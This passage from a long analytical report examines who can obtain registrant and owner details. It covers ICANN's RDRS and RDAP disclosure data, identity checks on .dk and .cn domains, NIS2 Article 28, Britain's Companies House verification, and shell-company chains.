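According to ICANN (2026), users looked up more than 40,400 domains during the pilot but filed only about 3,700 requests. Intellectual property owners made 32 per cent of the requests and law enforcement 16 per cent. Registrars approved 26 per cent of requests and denied 55 per cent. Domain Brief's *Warum es kein einheitliches System für Domaindaten gibt* (2026), an article in a German trade newsletter, puts approvals at 29 per cent and denials at 61 per cent. The percentages seem to have different denominators, since 26 per cent of 3,700 requests and 29 per cent of the 3,337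 closed requests both come to about 965 approvals.

Many registrars never joined, and some that did soon left:

| Date | Participating registrars | Share of generic domains |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 56 | 51% |
| February 2025 | 95 | 60% |
| November 2025 | 80 | 46% |

Tucows, a large registrar, left a month after the peak. Domain Brief reports that about 20 per cent of the requests Tucows had recently received were misdirected, often from domain owners who wanted help with their own accounts. The system had no way to redirect these requests, so they counted as denials. Tucows also objected that ICANN would receive personal and business data it should not have. *Huge registrars flee from RDRS* (Murphy, 2025) reports that ten more registrars withdrew in June 2025.

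At the end of the pilot, a victim who requested the contact record for a randomly chosen generic domain would have had roughly a one in eight chance of approval. There was a 46 per cent chance that the domain's registrar took part, and about a 29 per cent chance that a participating registrar would approve a request (0.46 × 0.29 ≈ 0.13). This estimate is rough because real requests do not concern random domains, and it leaves out requests made directly to registrars. Even an approved request may produce a false name.

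Not every denial is a failure. If the service approved every request, anyone could get a registrant's contact details by filling in a form, much as anyone could look them up in the old WHOIS. According to ICANN's *RDRS Standing Committee Work Session* (2024), the committee overseeing the pilot thought that weighing the requester's need against the registrant's privacy was harder than checking who the requester was. The committee also noted that each response took considerable time and money.

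Tucows' own disclosure system suggests that a registrar can grant a much larger share of requests. OpenSRS (2026), the company's wholesale arm, reports 118 requests in the first three months of 2026 and a disclosure rate of 80 per cent, its highest so far, which it attributes partly to better-informed requesters. The 80 and 29 per cent rates are not strictly comparable, since the periods and counting rules differ, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain entirely.

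Approvals through the RDRS took an average of 14.09 days in April 2024, compared with 6.73 days since the launch (Murphy, 2024, *It now takes TWO WEEKS to get a Whois record with RDRS*). By March 2025 the average had fallen to 3.3 days, though requests had also fallen to 91 that month (Murphy, 2025, *Private Whois requests hit new low after Tucows quits RDRS*). Someone trying to warn customers about a fake bank probably can't wait two weeks, as a trademark lawyer can, and will go to the hosting company instead.

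The small number of requests is hard to interpret. ICANN's committee observed that many requesters still went directly to registrars. Others may have given up, or found they could do without the registrant's name. At Tucows, yearly requests fell from just over 2,000 in 2018 to just under 500 in 2025, according to OpenSRS's *Tiered Access Directory (TACO)*, but one requester accounted for the early surge in requests.

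### RDAP and the 2025 policy

On 28 January 2025 ICANN retired WHOIS as the lookup system for generic domains in favour of the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP), according to the data vendor WhoisFreaks. RDAP returns records in a standard format over an encrypted connection, and it can vary the amount of detail by user. A registrar could, for instance, give a police force a login that opens full records. The protocol does not specify who should get such a login. Lu and colleagues found no instructions for obtaining authorisation in the early RDAP systems they examined.

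According to ICANN, its Registration Data Policy took effect on 21 August 2025 and gave registrars and registries new duties in handling disclosure requests. Enforcement has been modest so far. ICANN's *gTLD Registration Data Disclosure Requirements Post‑Registration Data Policy* (2026) reports 77 complaints between September 2025 and March 2026. ICANN closed 47 of them as out of scope and investigated registrars in 26 cases.

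Some of the rejected complaints concerned domains held by a proxy. ICANN interprets the duty as applying to redacted information, and a proxy's own details are already public, so the registrar has nothing more to disclose. ICANN's *Enforcement of Non-Public Registration Data Disclosure Request Obligations* confirms that the duty does not extend to the customer behind the proxy.

This is a large gap, because registrars have been moving customers from redaction to proxies. When Interisle repeated its count in January 2024, proxies covered 58.2 per cent of generic domains, twice the share of late 2020, while redacted records had fallen to 31 per cent. Registrars supply most of these proxies, so the company that receives a request often has some record of the customer. ICANN's disclosure rules do not oblige it to disclose that record. ICANN's *RDRS Standing Committee Findings Report* (2025) advised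 ICANN's policy council to consider whether registrars should have to review requests for data held by their affiliated proxies. Some registrars already disclose this data voluntarily.

The RDRS remains in place as a stopgap. On 30 October 2025 ICANN's board extended it for up to two years, and registrars can still choose not to take part. ICANN's community had planned a more ambitious system that would assess and answer requests as well as forward them, but in 2022 ICANN estimated that it could cost up to $107 million a year. In October 2026 access to the withheld data was still among the priorities of the policy council's new chair, according to Domain Brief's *Samantha Demetriou von Verisign führt den GNSO Council* (2026).

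### Withheld from the public, or out of reach

The redaction made registrants' details private and left each registrar to decide who could still get them. The first choice did not require the second, since requests for the details behind British number plates go to one office, the DVLA. A victim seeking a domain registrant's details may have to ask any one of many registrars, which apply their own standards and have little to gain from granting the request.

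ICANN could close much of the gap without publishing anyone's home address. It could require every registrar to accept requests through one channel and answer them by a deadline, including requests about customers who use the registrar's own proxy service. It has started with the most urgent cases. CircleID's *ICANN to Test FBI and INTERPOL Authentication Systems* reports on trials that would let registrars recognise genuine police requests, in preparation for a rule requiring them to answer urgent ones within 24 hours. This would not help a small business that requests contact details without police involvement.

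If registrars published the contact details of companies, which have a much weaker claim to privacy, fewer people would need to ask for them. Domain Brief's *Bei der Unterscheidung juristischer Personen bleibt vorerst alles beim Alten* (2026) reports that Germany's .de registry has published these details since December 2025 under an EU cybersecurity law. In August 2026 ICANN's board declined to require the same for generic domains.

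The history of domain names supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a victim can still find the responsible person when a registry is closed to the public, as long as someone must answer the victim's request in time. ICANN closed the records in about a week, but more than eight years later, a victim's chance of getting that person's name still depends on which registrar sold the domain and whether a proxy holds it.

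## Identity checks on .dk and .cn domain names

China's .cn registry began requiring proof of identity from registrants in December 2009, and Denmark's .dk registry did the same in November 2017. ICANN has never required this for generic domains such as .com. Because both changes have clear dates, researchers can compare abuse before and after them. Fake shops almost disappeared from .dk, and spammers almost stopped registering .cn names. But the spammers moved to Russian domain names, and the total amount of spam stayed the same.

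### How Denmark checks registrants

A Danish law that came into force in March 2014 requires the .dk registry to validate registrants' details where possible, and the registry began doing so in March 2015, according to Hogan Lovells' *New validation procedure for '.dk' domain name registrants* (2015). The registry, then called DK Hostmaster and now Punktum dk, at first checked Danish registrants' details against the state's population and business registers. A match showed that the named person existed, but not that this person had registered the domain. According to its parent organisation, DIFO, the registry therefore also posted a letter to every registrant so that victims of identity theft could object.

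In November 2017 the registry made Danish registrants prove their identity with NemID, the national electronic ID, which MitID has since replaced. It began to score foreign applicants for risk, drawing partly on what it had learned from more than 2,000 seized domains. DIFO's *Increase trust* (2018), a slide presentation, lists three possible outcomes for a foreign applicant:

- If the registry finds no risk, the domain goes live.
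- If the risk is low, the domain goes live, but the registrant has 30 days to prove their identity.
- If the risk is high, the domain stays offline until the registrant has proved their identity.

Punktum dk's current rules, set out in *Data and ID verification of registrants*, give foreign registrants 25 days to send documents if the registry selects them for an identity check. Private individuals must send a photo ID, proof of address and a selfie, while companies must send two documents from a public authority and proof of address. Foreign registrants who are not selected only have to click a link in an email.

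### The fall in fake shops

DIFO commissioned a series of counts of .dk web shops that appeared to be scams, mostly sellers of counterfeit goods. It published the results in *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone* and *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down*.

| Date of count | Suspected scam shops | Share of active .dk shops |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 3,075 | 6.73% |
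| End of March 2018 | 475 | 1.03% |
| About the start of 2019 | About 50 | 0.12% |

The police were also seizing domains at the time. Truelsen, who ran the registry, reports in *Fighting online crime is a long and tough battle with no end in sight* that it handed over 700 domains in 2016 and 918 in the first ten months of 2017. At the 2017 rate of about 92 a month, seizures would have removed fewer than 400 shops between the first two counts, but the number of shops fell by 2,600. Unless the police made an unusually large seizure that winter, the identity checks probably account for most of the drop.

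Germany's .de registry made no identity checks in 2018, and consumer groups there were receiving a steady 10 to 20 complaints about fake shops a month, according to Verbraucherzentrale's *Fake-Shops* (2018). In one case, a cycling club found a clothing shop on a domain it had given up. The new registrant had listed a street that did not exist in the town named, but the registry declined to delete the domain. Prosecutors dropped the case, partly because nobody with the registrant's name was registered at the address. A few hundred complaints allow only a crude comparison with Denmark, but they suggest that something specific to Denmark caused the fall in fake shops there.

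By June 2018 the Danish registry had removed 3,816 domains because their registrants had not proved their identity. According to a footnote in DIFO's presentation, the registry rejected a registrant's documents in only four cases. In almost all the others, the registrant never replied. The checks thus closed thousands of shops without revealing who ran them, even to customers the shops had cheated.

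The drop of 3,000 may have come from a handful of operators deciding to stop using .dk. Securing Industry reports that the EU's intellectual property office studied similar shops in Sweden, Germany, Britain and Spain, and concluded that what looked like thousands of unrelated shops probably belonged to one or a few businesses.

### Paper forms and spam in China

In 2007 and 2008 the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs .cn, promoted domains at one yuan each, or 10 to 15 US cents. By the end of 2008 there were 13 million .cn domains, more than for any other country's domain ending, according to CENTR's *Evolution of .CN Registrations*. Spam and inaccurate contact records also increased.

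State television then reported that some sales agents were accepting incomplete or false details. CNNIC suspended three agents and stopped individuals from applying, as Shine's *Individuals banned from .cn application* describes. From 14 December 2009, a business that wanted a .cn domain had to submit a paper form stamped with its seal, along with its business licence and the applicant's identity card. The lowest price also rose to 69 yuan, about $10.

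Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, measured how spammers responded. They collected the domains advertised in spam between mid-November 2009 and mid-March 2010, mostly from mailboxes set up to catch spam, and looked up the registration dates of a random sample of 1,000.

New spam registrations under .cn nearly stopped within days. Spammers had rarely used Russia's .ru, but they registered a burst of names there in December, and from mid-January they registered about as many as they previously had under .cn. Their spam kept advertising .cn sites for another six weeks, apparently because they had stockpiled cheap names, and then switched to .ru sites within one week in late January. Liu and colleagues found no change in the total volume of spam.

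The .cn case is a poor test of identity checks alone, because the price rose at the same time. A spammer who needed 1,000 throwaway domains would have paid 1,000 yuan under the old promotion and 69,000 yuan afterwards. That increase alone might have driven spammers away. Liu and colleagues emphasise price, and note that the spammers moved to the next cheapest domain ending. The case is much better evidence of what offenders do once a registry becomes unattractive, for whatever reason.

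Closing domains already in use does more damage to spammers. Liu and colleagues also studied the registrar eNom, which agreed in September 2010 to act against illegal online pharmacies. Their spam data included 1,223 pharmacy domains at eNom. The registrar put 825 on hold, so the spammers lost what they had invested in those domains. Another 151 moved to other registrars, 100 of them to the same one within three days. But eNom had sold only 9 per cent of the pharmacy domains in the data, so most of the trade was unaffected.

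### How abuse moves between registries

Suppose 1,000 scammers use a lax registry that charges $1 per domain, while 200 use a second registry that charges $5. Each domain earns its scammer $50 before browsers block it. The first registry then starts requiring identity documents. Of its 1,000 scammers, 50 give up, 50 get through with forged papers, and 900 move to the second registry, because an extra $4 is little compared with the $50 a domain earns.

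| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scammers at the first registry | 1,000 | 50 |
| Scammers at the second registry | 200 | 1,100 |
| Total | 1,200 | 1,150 |

In this invented example, the first registry can truthfully report that abuse has fallen by 95 per cent, although the total has fallen by only about 4 per cent. Real offenders do look for cheap domains. In *INFERMAL*, Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) studied what attracts criminals to particular registrars and domain endings. Domains used for phishing cost $4.71 on average, compared with $8.62 for legitimate ones, according to CADE's *ICANN’s new study examines attacker preferences in domain registration*.

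DIFO's counts cover only .dk, so they cannot show how many of the 3,000 fake shops reopened under other domain endings. Punktum dk's *dk a secure domain* reports that only 7 of the 3,578 domains on Danish internet providers' court-ordered block lists are .dk names, while 1,009 are .com names. This is consistent with shops moving away from .dk, but the lists would probably look similar even if none had moved, because Danish authorities can have a .dk domain seized or suspended and so have less need to block it.

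Moving probably hurt the fake shops more than the spammers. Few people who click on a link in spam care whether it ends in .cn or .ru, whereas Danish shoppers may well trust a .dk address more than a foreign one. But a shop can look Danish in other ways, such as by using a Danish name. The Local reports a warning from Denmark's consumer ombudsman about shops run from China or elsewhere abroad, with Hannejensen.com as one example. Verbraucherzentrale found that 70 per cent of visits to a sample of fake shops came from mobile devices, on which the web address is often hard to see.

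### Article 28 of the EU's NIS2 directive

Offenders would find it harder to move if many registries made checks at once. Article 28 of NIS2, a cybersecurity directive that the EU adopted in 2022, moves towards this by requiring registries and registrars to hold each registrant's name, email address and phone number (Official Journal of the EU, 2022). They must also have procedures, including verification, to ensure that these records are accurate and complete. The duty applies to companies outside the EU that sell domains there, so it covers many sellers of .com names.

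But Article 28 does not specify who must verify the data, which details they must verify or how, as SIDN, the Dutch registry, points out in *Uniform implementation of NIS2 article 28 remains a long way off*. Each member state must decide this when it writes the directive into national law. Moynihan (2024) reports in *Trends in the Transposition Journey of Art 28 of NIS2* that only Belgium, Croatia, Italy and Lithuania did so by the October 2024 deadline. The European Commission opened proceedings against the other 23 states. Germany's law took effect on 6 December 2025, almost 14 months late, according to CircleID's *NIS2*.

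By mid-2026 registries in countries that had acted were making quite different checks. IP Twins' *NIS2 for Domain Name Managers* (2026), a registrar's guide for its customers, describes three of them:

| Ending | Check | Timing | If the registrant does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| .de (Germany) | Automated screening; the registrar verifies any details it flags | After registration or a change of owner or details | Deactivation after about 29 days, deletion 83 days later |
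| .pt (Portugal) | Phone number and email address of every new contact | Before registration or transfer | No registration or transfer |
| .hr (Croatia), paid domains | The owner's signed and stamped declaration that the details are accurate | May follow registration | No penalty so far |

All three are weaker than Denmark's electronic ID. A fraudster with a prepaid phone and a free email account could pass the Portuguese check, and Croatia relies on the registrant's own word. Some companies go further than their national registry. The German hosting firm Hetzner now uses an outside service to verify new customers' identities, according to webhosting.today's *NIS2 is reshaping hosting whether you are ready or not* (2026).

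A check after registration may also come too late. Liu and colleagues cite research on one spam network whose advertised domains lasted less than six days on average, so a spammer could finish with a flagged .de domain weeks before it was deactivated. Punktum dk plans to cut its own deadline from 30 days to 10 or fewer when someone complains about a domain or monitoring detects abuse.

Moynihan warns that some states may accept a simple email check to attract domain businesses, and that companies may choose the most lenient country. Article 28 could then move abuse from one EU country to another. But even weak checks everywhere would remove some of the places where abuse is easiest.

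### What identity checks cost

Honest registrants can lose their domains too. *China domain name registrations plummeting* (Murphy, 2010) reports that the number of .cn domains fell from 13.45 million in December 2009 to 9.53 million two months later. It eventually fell to less than 4 million. CENTR describes the lost domains as mainly illicit, but that is hard to believe because the rules excluded every private individual. *China Confirms Decline In Domain Registrations* (Clendenin, 2010) reports that the rules encouraged people to register .com names instead. Some of the fall was unrelated to the identity checks, since many owners would not have renewed a one-yuan domain at the full price. CNNIC later let individuals register again with a personal ID.

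Denmark's identity checks seem to have done much less harm than China's. DIFO's percentages imply that the number of .dk shops not under suspicion rose from about 42,600 in November 2017 to about 45,600 in March 2018, so there is no sign that honest shops left in large numbers. The counts don't cover personal websites, whose owners may be more likely to overlook an email from the registry.

Forgery is harder to measure, because the four submissions that Denmark's registry rejected include only documents it recognised as inadequate. A good forgery would have passed. Electronic ID largely solves the problem of forgery for residents, but foreigners still send in documents. China's demand for a business licence made the identity check depend partly on the company register, because an offender who can form a company can obtain a genuine licence.

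The most serious danger is that a state can use the records against its critics. CNNIC had promised that the new rules would not affect existing domains, but in February 2010 it demanded documents from Chinese nationals who already held .cn domains. In March, Christine Jones of the registrar Go Daddy testified to the US Congress that the demand applied to about 1,200 of its customers. Each had to supply a photograph, business identification and a signed form for Go Daddy to forward to CNNIC. Only about 20 per cent agreed, and the rest risked losing their domains. Go Daddy stopped selling new .cn domains, citing its customers' security and the effect on free expression, though the paperwork would also have been expensive.

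Sharon Hom of the group Human Rights in China told the same hearing about Liu Xiaobo, a writer whom a Beijing court had sentenced to 11 years in prison, largely for essays he had published online. The police hardly needed a domain registry to find Liu, who was a well-known dissident, but someone who ran a critical website anonymously had good reason not to send CNNIC a photograph. The risk to registrants depends less on how strict the identity check is than on how the state uses the information. Denmark's registry probably knows its residents' identities more reliably than CNNIC did, and it publishes their names unless they have name and address protection.

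In both countries, offenders mostly responded to the new rules by leaving the national domain, so the registries' records became more accurate but seldom revealed who the offenders were. Identity checks by a registry can therefore help a victim only if the offender has a reason to stay. Other registries could give offenders that reason by making similar checks, and shoppers, banks and mail filters could do so by treating domains from registries without such checks as less trustworthy.

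## Britain's company register before and after identity checks

A foreign company that registers a .dk domain may have to submit official company papers, and China's .cn registry once required a business licence. Such checks are only as reliable as the company register behind the papers. Until 2024, Britain's register accepted almost any name people entered. Anyone could search it for free, and outsiders found thousands of suspicious entries, but a second search a year later found many of the same problems. Since November 2025, Britain has been requiring company directors and owners to prove who they are.

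### Filings that nobody checked

Companies House, the government agency that keeps the register, records each company's directors, registered address and annual filings. Since 2016 it has also recorded beneficial owners, whom British law calls people with significant control (PSCs). Global Witness (2018), an anti-corruption group, explains the rules in *The Companies We Keep*. A PSC is someone who meets at least one of these conditions:

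- They hold more than 25 per cent of the shares.
- They hold more than 25 per cent of the voting rights.
- They can appoint or remove most of the board.
- They have significant influence or control in some other way, including through a trust.

The public can see each PSC's name, nationality, month and year of birth, and a correspondence address. A company may name another company as its PSC, but only if that company has to disclose its own owners.

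In 2018 one formation agent, a firm that sets up companies for customers, charged £14 and could set one up in six hours. Money-laundering rules required these agents to check their customers' identities. But people formed about 40 per cent of new companies directly through Companies House, which had no such duty. Global Witness' *UK government's no questions asked approach to companies* traces the problem to the agency's lack of powers and resources to ask questions.

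Someone forming a company could therefore enter an invented name, or a stranger's name and address, and nobody would check with the stranger. The Swedish journalist Colliander (2026) reports in *Kalle Anka i styrelsen* that directors had appeared on the register under names such as Donald Duck. A stolen name is harder to spot than a cartoon character's because the entry looks normal and the victim may not know about it. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) lists fake and stolen identities among the reasons for the later checks.

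### What the open data showed

Companies House published the PSC register as open data, which anyone could download in bulk and analyse. After it dropped its search fees in June 2015, use of its company data grew from about 6 million paid requests a year to more than 2 billion free searches. By contrast, a closed arrangement for sharing ownership data between Britain and its overseas territories had handled only about 70 requests since 2016.

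Global Witness and volunteer data scientists from DataKind UK analysed more than 10 million company records in 2018. Most companies had simple ownership, and 87 per cent named at least one person with significant control (PSC), but the analysts found several patterns that could hide an owner. Global Witness' *Revealed UK faces serious corruption and money laundering risks* reports a second count made a year later.

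| Pattern | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Company declares that it has no PSC | 335,010 | 336,224 |
| Company names a foreign company as its owner | 10,150 | 8,872 |
| Company's PSC controls more than 100 companies | Over 9,000 | 6,711 |
| Company belongs to a loop of companies that own one another | 328 | 487 |

Companies often have an innocent reason for declaring that they have no person with significant control (PSC). A company with five equal shareholders has no PSC, because each holds only 20 per cent. But at one business centre in Leeds, 95 per cent of 1,157 companies declared that they had none. A man with two convictions for fraud and tax evasion was the director of 761 companies that made this declaration.

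Loops, in which company A names company B as its owner and B names A, are much harder to excuse because company law forbids circular shareholding. A reader who follows these entries never reaches a human being.

Other entries were wrong. Comsure's *Analysing the UK Register* (2021) repeats Global Witness's finding that about 4,000 PSCs were listed as under two years old, including one not yet born. Knobel and Seabarron (2020) cite 500 ways of writing "British" in the nationality field. Such errors can protect owners, whether dishonest or careless. PSCs had no unique number in the data, so an investigator looking for all of one person's companies had to match names, birth months and addresses, and could miss some if the spellings differed.

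### Visible errors that stayed

The number of companies in ownership loops rose by almost half between the two counts, although a short program can find every loop in the data. To deal with them, Companies House therefore needed the power to demand an explanation and the staff to follow it up, rather than better information.

Openness had some good effects. Companies House replaced some of its free-text fields with menus, so people could no longer enter new spellings of "British". Scottish limited partnerships, which had featured in several money-laundering scandals, had to name their people with significant control (PSCs) from June 2017. By the end of that year, people were forming 80 per cent fewer of these partnerships than at the peak in late 2015. Some of their users may have switched to other kinds of company, as spammers switched from .cn to .ru domains. In addition, 35 per cent of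 the partnerships on the register said they had not finished identifying their PSCs.

Press coverage also led to a correction when one of a company's owners was prominent. In 2017 a new property company declared that it had no PSC, although the cabinet minister Jeremy Hunt and his wife each owned more than 25 per cent. Newspapers reported his undeclared stake in April 2018, and he apologised for what his spokesman called an accountant's error. Reporters have much less reason to examine an obscure shell company.

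Three obscure UK companies attracted attention because of the sums involved. PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest lender, sued its former owners in Britain, alleging that about $1.7 billion from fraudulent loans had gone to the three companies. The former owners denied wrongdoing. In 2017 all three companies declared that they believed they had no person with significant control (PSC). Early the next year two of them named as their PSC a man with an address in the Ukrainian city where the bank has its headquarters. Reuters looked for the companies at their London addresses and found no sign of them. Companies House had accepted both the declarations and the man's name without asking for proof.

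### Foreign owners of British property

In 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Britain created the Register of Overseas Entities. A foreign company that owns British land must name its beneficial owners in the register, unless it acquired the land before 1999. A regulated professional in Britain must verify the information. The overseas register had identity checks about three years before the main company register did, so its results give an early indication of what such checks can achieve.

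Advani, Poux and colleagues (*Catch me if you can*, 2023) compared the register with land records for England and Wales. They counted a property as adequately covered only if the public could identify at least one person who benefited from it and could rule out hidden co-owners. Of 152,000 properties held through overseas entities, 109,000 (71 per cent) failed this test.

The test is demanding, and the government did not accept it. It thought that the register was meant to show who owned the foreign company, even if someone else benefited from the property, and that only officials needed to see information about trusts. Even by that standard, Advani and colleagues found that essential information was missing for 31 per cent of properties.

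The properties fell through several gaps, and some fell through more than one:

| Gap | Properties affected |
|---|---|
| The foreign company has no matching entry in the register | 15,000 |
| The entry names no beneficial owner | 11,000 |
| The entry names people with control but nobody who benefits | 7,300 |
| A trust is involved | At least 69,000 |
| An unincorporated partnership is involved | At least 2,400 |
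| The entry names a company as beneficial owner | 69,000 |

Company names often differ slightly between the two sets of records, so some of the 15,000 unmatched properties involve no lawbreaking. Advani and colleagues estimated that the owners of 9,000 to 13,000 of them had failed to register.

Trusts account for much more of the problem. In a trust, a person or company called the trustee manages an asset for someone else's benefit. Suppose a professional trustee in Jersey holds the shares of a company that owns a London house, and a family in another country gets the rent. If the trustee is registered as the company's beneficial owner, Companies House also receives the family's names but withholds them from the public.

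If the Jersey company was itself the trustee, the register had an even larger gap. The company had to name its own shareholders, who might have no stake in the house, and did not have to mention the family. A reader would see a named, verified person and reasonably assume that this was the owner. Advani and colleagues call such an entry misleading and worse than a blank one, which would at least show that the owner was missing. They found at least 700 such companies, with 18,000 properties, by searching company names for words such as "trustee" and "nominee" (a trustee who just holds an asset and follows the real owner's instructions). The true total is probably higher, because a trustee company can have any name.

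The professionals' checks did little about these problems. Advani and colleagues cite an earlier review that found the checks effective at confirming people's identities but not at confirming that they were owners. Professionals also did not have to verify a company's claim that it had no beneficial owner to declare.

The government later consulted on opening up the trust data, according to the International Bar Association's *UK government consults on access to trust data*. In November 2025, a speaker in Parliament cited Transparency International UK's finding that the register had not flagged about £700 million of property linked to sanctioned Russians in 2022, according to Parallel Parliament's *Financial Transparency* (2025). Owners had until the end of January 2023 to register, so some of that gap may have been property whose owners had not yet filed.

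### The 2023 Act

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave the registrars who run Companies House legal objectives to keep the register accurate and to stop companies from carrying out unlawful activities. From 4 March 2024, the agency could query new filings, begin removing false information and share more data with law enforcement, according to Companies House's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* (2024). It can also reject a filing, according to Chambers' *Companies House identity verification and economic crime compliance obligations*.

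Identity checks came later. Most people can complete them online and free of charge:

1. The person signs in to GOV.UK One Login, the government's identity service. They supply photo ID, such as a British driving licence or a biometric passport from any country, along with their address and the year they moved in.
2. They receive an 11-digit personal code, which ICAEW's *Companies House cracks down on ID non-compliance* describes.
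3. They submit the code for each role they hold. Southworth (2026), in *Six months into Companies House identity verification process*, explains that a director of several companies verifies once but has to supply the code separately for each.

Instead of using One Login, a person can ask an authorised agent, such as an accountant or solicitor, to verify them. The agent must already be supervised in Britain under anti-money-laundering rules. ACCA's *Companies House identity verification* warns accountants that an agent takes full legal responsibility for its checks and can face suspension, fines or prosecution if the checks fall short. These penalties give agents a reason to be careful that domain registrars mostly lacked under the old WHOIS rules. But agents earn money from the customers they are supposed to screen, and researchers posing as customers have found that some formation agents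 ask for very little identification.

Identity checks were voluntary from 8 April 2025 and became compulsory on 18 November. Since then, directors have had to verify their identities before their company can be formed. A new company's PSCs have until 14 days after it is formed, so a short-lived company could do some business before its supposed owner had verified their identity. Existing directors had to verify by the time of their company's next annual confirmation statement, which confirms that its register entry is up to date. These statements fell due on various dates up to 17 November 2026.

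### The register after one year

Companies House expected 6 to 7 million people to verify their identities. By the end of June 2026, only 55 per cent of directors and 42 per cent of people with significant control had reported a verified identity (Geary, 2026, *Millions of directors still unverified*). By 11 November, 88.1 per cent of companies had met the requirements linked to their confirmation statements, and Companies House described another 11.4 per cent as on a route to compliance or enforcement. The agency's total of 12.18 million verifications covers appointments, so a person with five directorships is counted five times (Salvador, 2026, *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*).

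Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that the checks also led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data. If each correction concerned a different appointment, about 0.6 per cent of verified appointments were corrected. The figure may be low because most entries were already right, or because people with false entries have not come forward. Honest directors had good reason to verify, so the companies whose directors have not done so probably include far more than their share of bad ones.

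Shareflo's *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought* examines some of these companies. Since a company can't file its confirmation statement until all its directors have verified their identities, a false director should cause a late filing. Shareflo excluded companies with no human director and those that had been just as late the year before. At the start of September 2026, it counted 52,397 remaining companies whose statements were seriously late. Within three weeks, 13,401 of them had filed. Of the other 38,996, Shareflo could find only 5,321 with evidence that every director had verified elsewhere. That left 33,675 companies, or about 1 per cent of the private companies it studied, with at least one director who might not exist.

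This evidence is suggestive at best. Shareflo sells compliance software, so it benefits from concern about late filings, and it acknowledges that its data do not show fraud at any particular company. Directors also miss deadlines because they are disorganised or have abandoned a failed business. But the delays fit the timing of the checks. The number of companies between one and twelve months late rose by 138.5 per cent in a year, while the number with very long delays hardly changed.

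Enforcement has so far caught real people in cases of late or missing verification. In September 2026 the Insolvency Service, which prosecutes company offences, won its first convictions under the new rules. A court fined three directors between £80 and £307, plus costs (Insolvency Service, *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House*, 2026). Two had acted as directors while unverified but had completed the checks by the time they came to court. The third had verified his own identity but let a colleague carry on unverified. Prosecutors cannot bring an invented director to court, so these cases are little guide to how many there are.

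Companies House can instead remove a company from the register, but it is unclear how often it has done so because of missing identity checks. The agency's one-year update mentions penalties, prosecutions and disqualifications, but no removals. *UK company dissolutions reach 787,120 as Crown collects £129m* (Ingham, 2026) reports that dissolutions rose by 8.3 per cent in 2025–26, but these include ordinary closures, and the checks were compulsory for less than five months of the financial year. Removing a company might also leave its real operator unknown, as happened with the fake shops on .dk.

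Some people who appear on the register or send it information do not yet have to verify their identity. In *Identity verification and other company law aspects of the economic crime* (2025), DLA Piper expected checks connected with companies that serve as directors, and with the officers of companies named as PSCs, to start only in late 2026 or 2027. PKF Francis Clark (2026) reports that people who file documents for a company will not have to verify before the end of 2027. Liang's *Companies House gains access to UK’s National Fraud Database* (2026) reports that Companies House has joined the database. This should help it recognise some known fraudsters who verify under their own names.

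### Real people who are not in control

A fraudster who can no longer invent a director can still pay a real person to act as one. A student, for example, might verify their identity with a genuine passport and then sign whatever documents arrive. The register would show the director's correct name and address, but the fraudster would still run the company.

Suppose fraudsters control 100 companies. The register lists invented people or unwitting strangers for 60 of them, paid stand-ins for 25, and the person really in control for 15. When identity checks begin, the fraudsters hire stand-ins for all 60 false entries. The share of entries that name a real and willing person rises from 40 to 100 per cent, but the share that name the person in control stays at 15 per cent. If the fraudsters instead abandon 20 of the 60 companies and hire stand-ins for the other 40, there are fewer frauds, but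 the share naming the person in control rises only to 15 in 80, about 19 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Stand-ins are still more useful to an investigator than invented names. A real person can identify whoever paid them, and may refuse the job for fear of prosecution. Companies House should also find it easier to notice someone who acts for hundreds of companies, now that each person uses one code for every role.

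Companies House's identity checks can establish that the person named in an entry exists, but not that they control the company. Establishing control requires asking who gives the instructions and receives the money. Advani and colleagues noted in 2023 that the checks planned for people with significant control would not attempt this. They supported an amendment that would have made shareholders state whether they held their shares for someone else, but the government opposed it. Such a statement would have helped where trustees were honest, though a fraudster could have lied.

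## Shell companies: who checks the owner and who may see the name

Someone who would rather not prove their identity to Companies House can form a company in another country. Formation agents and similar firms, called corporate service providers, set up companies for customers they may never meet. They often sell shell companies, which can own property, hold bank accounts and sign contracts but have no staff or business of their own. Setting one up can take only a few hours and cost only a few hundred dollars.

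Most shell companies are lawful. Businesses use them, for example, to hold shares in other companies or as neutral ground for a joint venture. But they are also common in corruption cases. *Global Shell Games*, Sharman's (2014) article about his book of the same name, cites a review of 213 such cases, 150 of which involved shell companies or, more rarely, trusts.

### A chain through two countries

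In December 2009 Thai forces seized a cargo plane carrying 35 tons of North Korean weapons to Iran. A New Zealand shell company, SP Trading, had hired the plane. *Global Shell Games* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that when investigators looked up the company's only director, Lu Zhang, she was working at a Burger King in Auckland and apparently knew nothing about the weapons. She was a nominee director, a stand-in whom a company formation firm had paid $15 for each document she signed, and she was also the director of scores of other companies. When the book came out, nobody had identified the people behind the shipment.

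A second company in another country makes the owner harder still to find. Suppose police in Germany are investigating an online shop that takes payments and sends nothing. Company A, formed in one country, runs the shop. Its public register entry shows a nominee director but no owner. Company B, formed in a second country, holds all of A's shares, and the person who owns B lives in a third. The police need at least three legal requests:

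1. They ask the first country to make company A's provider open its files, which name company B.
2. They ask the second country to make company B's provider do the same. If that provider was careful, it has a copy of the owner's passport.
3. They ask the third country to question the owner or freeze the money.

The police have to send these requests one at a time, because they need each answer to know where to send the next. If each request has a 70 per cent chance of success (an invented figure), the police learn the owner's name in 49 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.7) and can act against the owner in 34 per cent. With five companies in five countries, they learn the name in only 17 per cent. Each extra company may cost the owner a few hundred dollars and requires the police to make another request to a foreign government.

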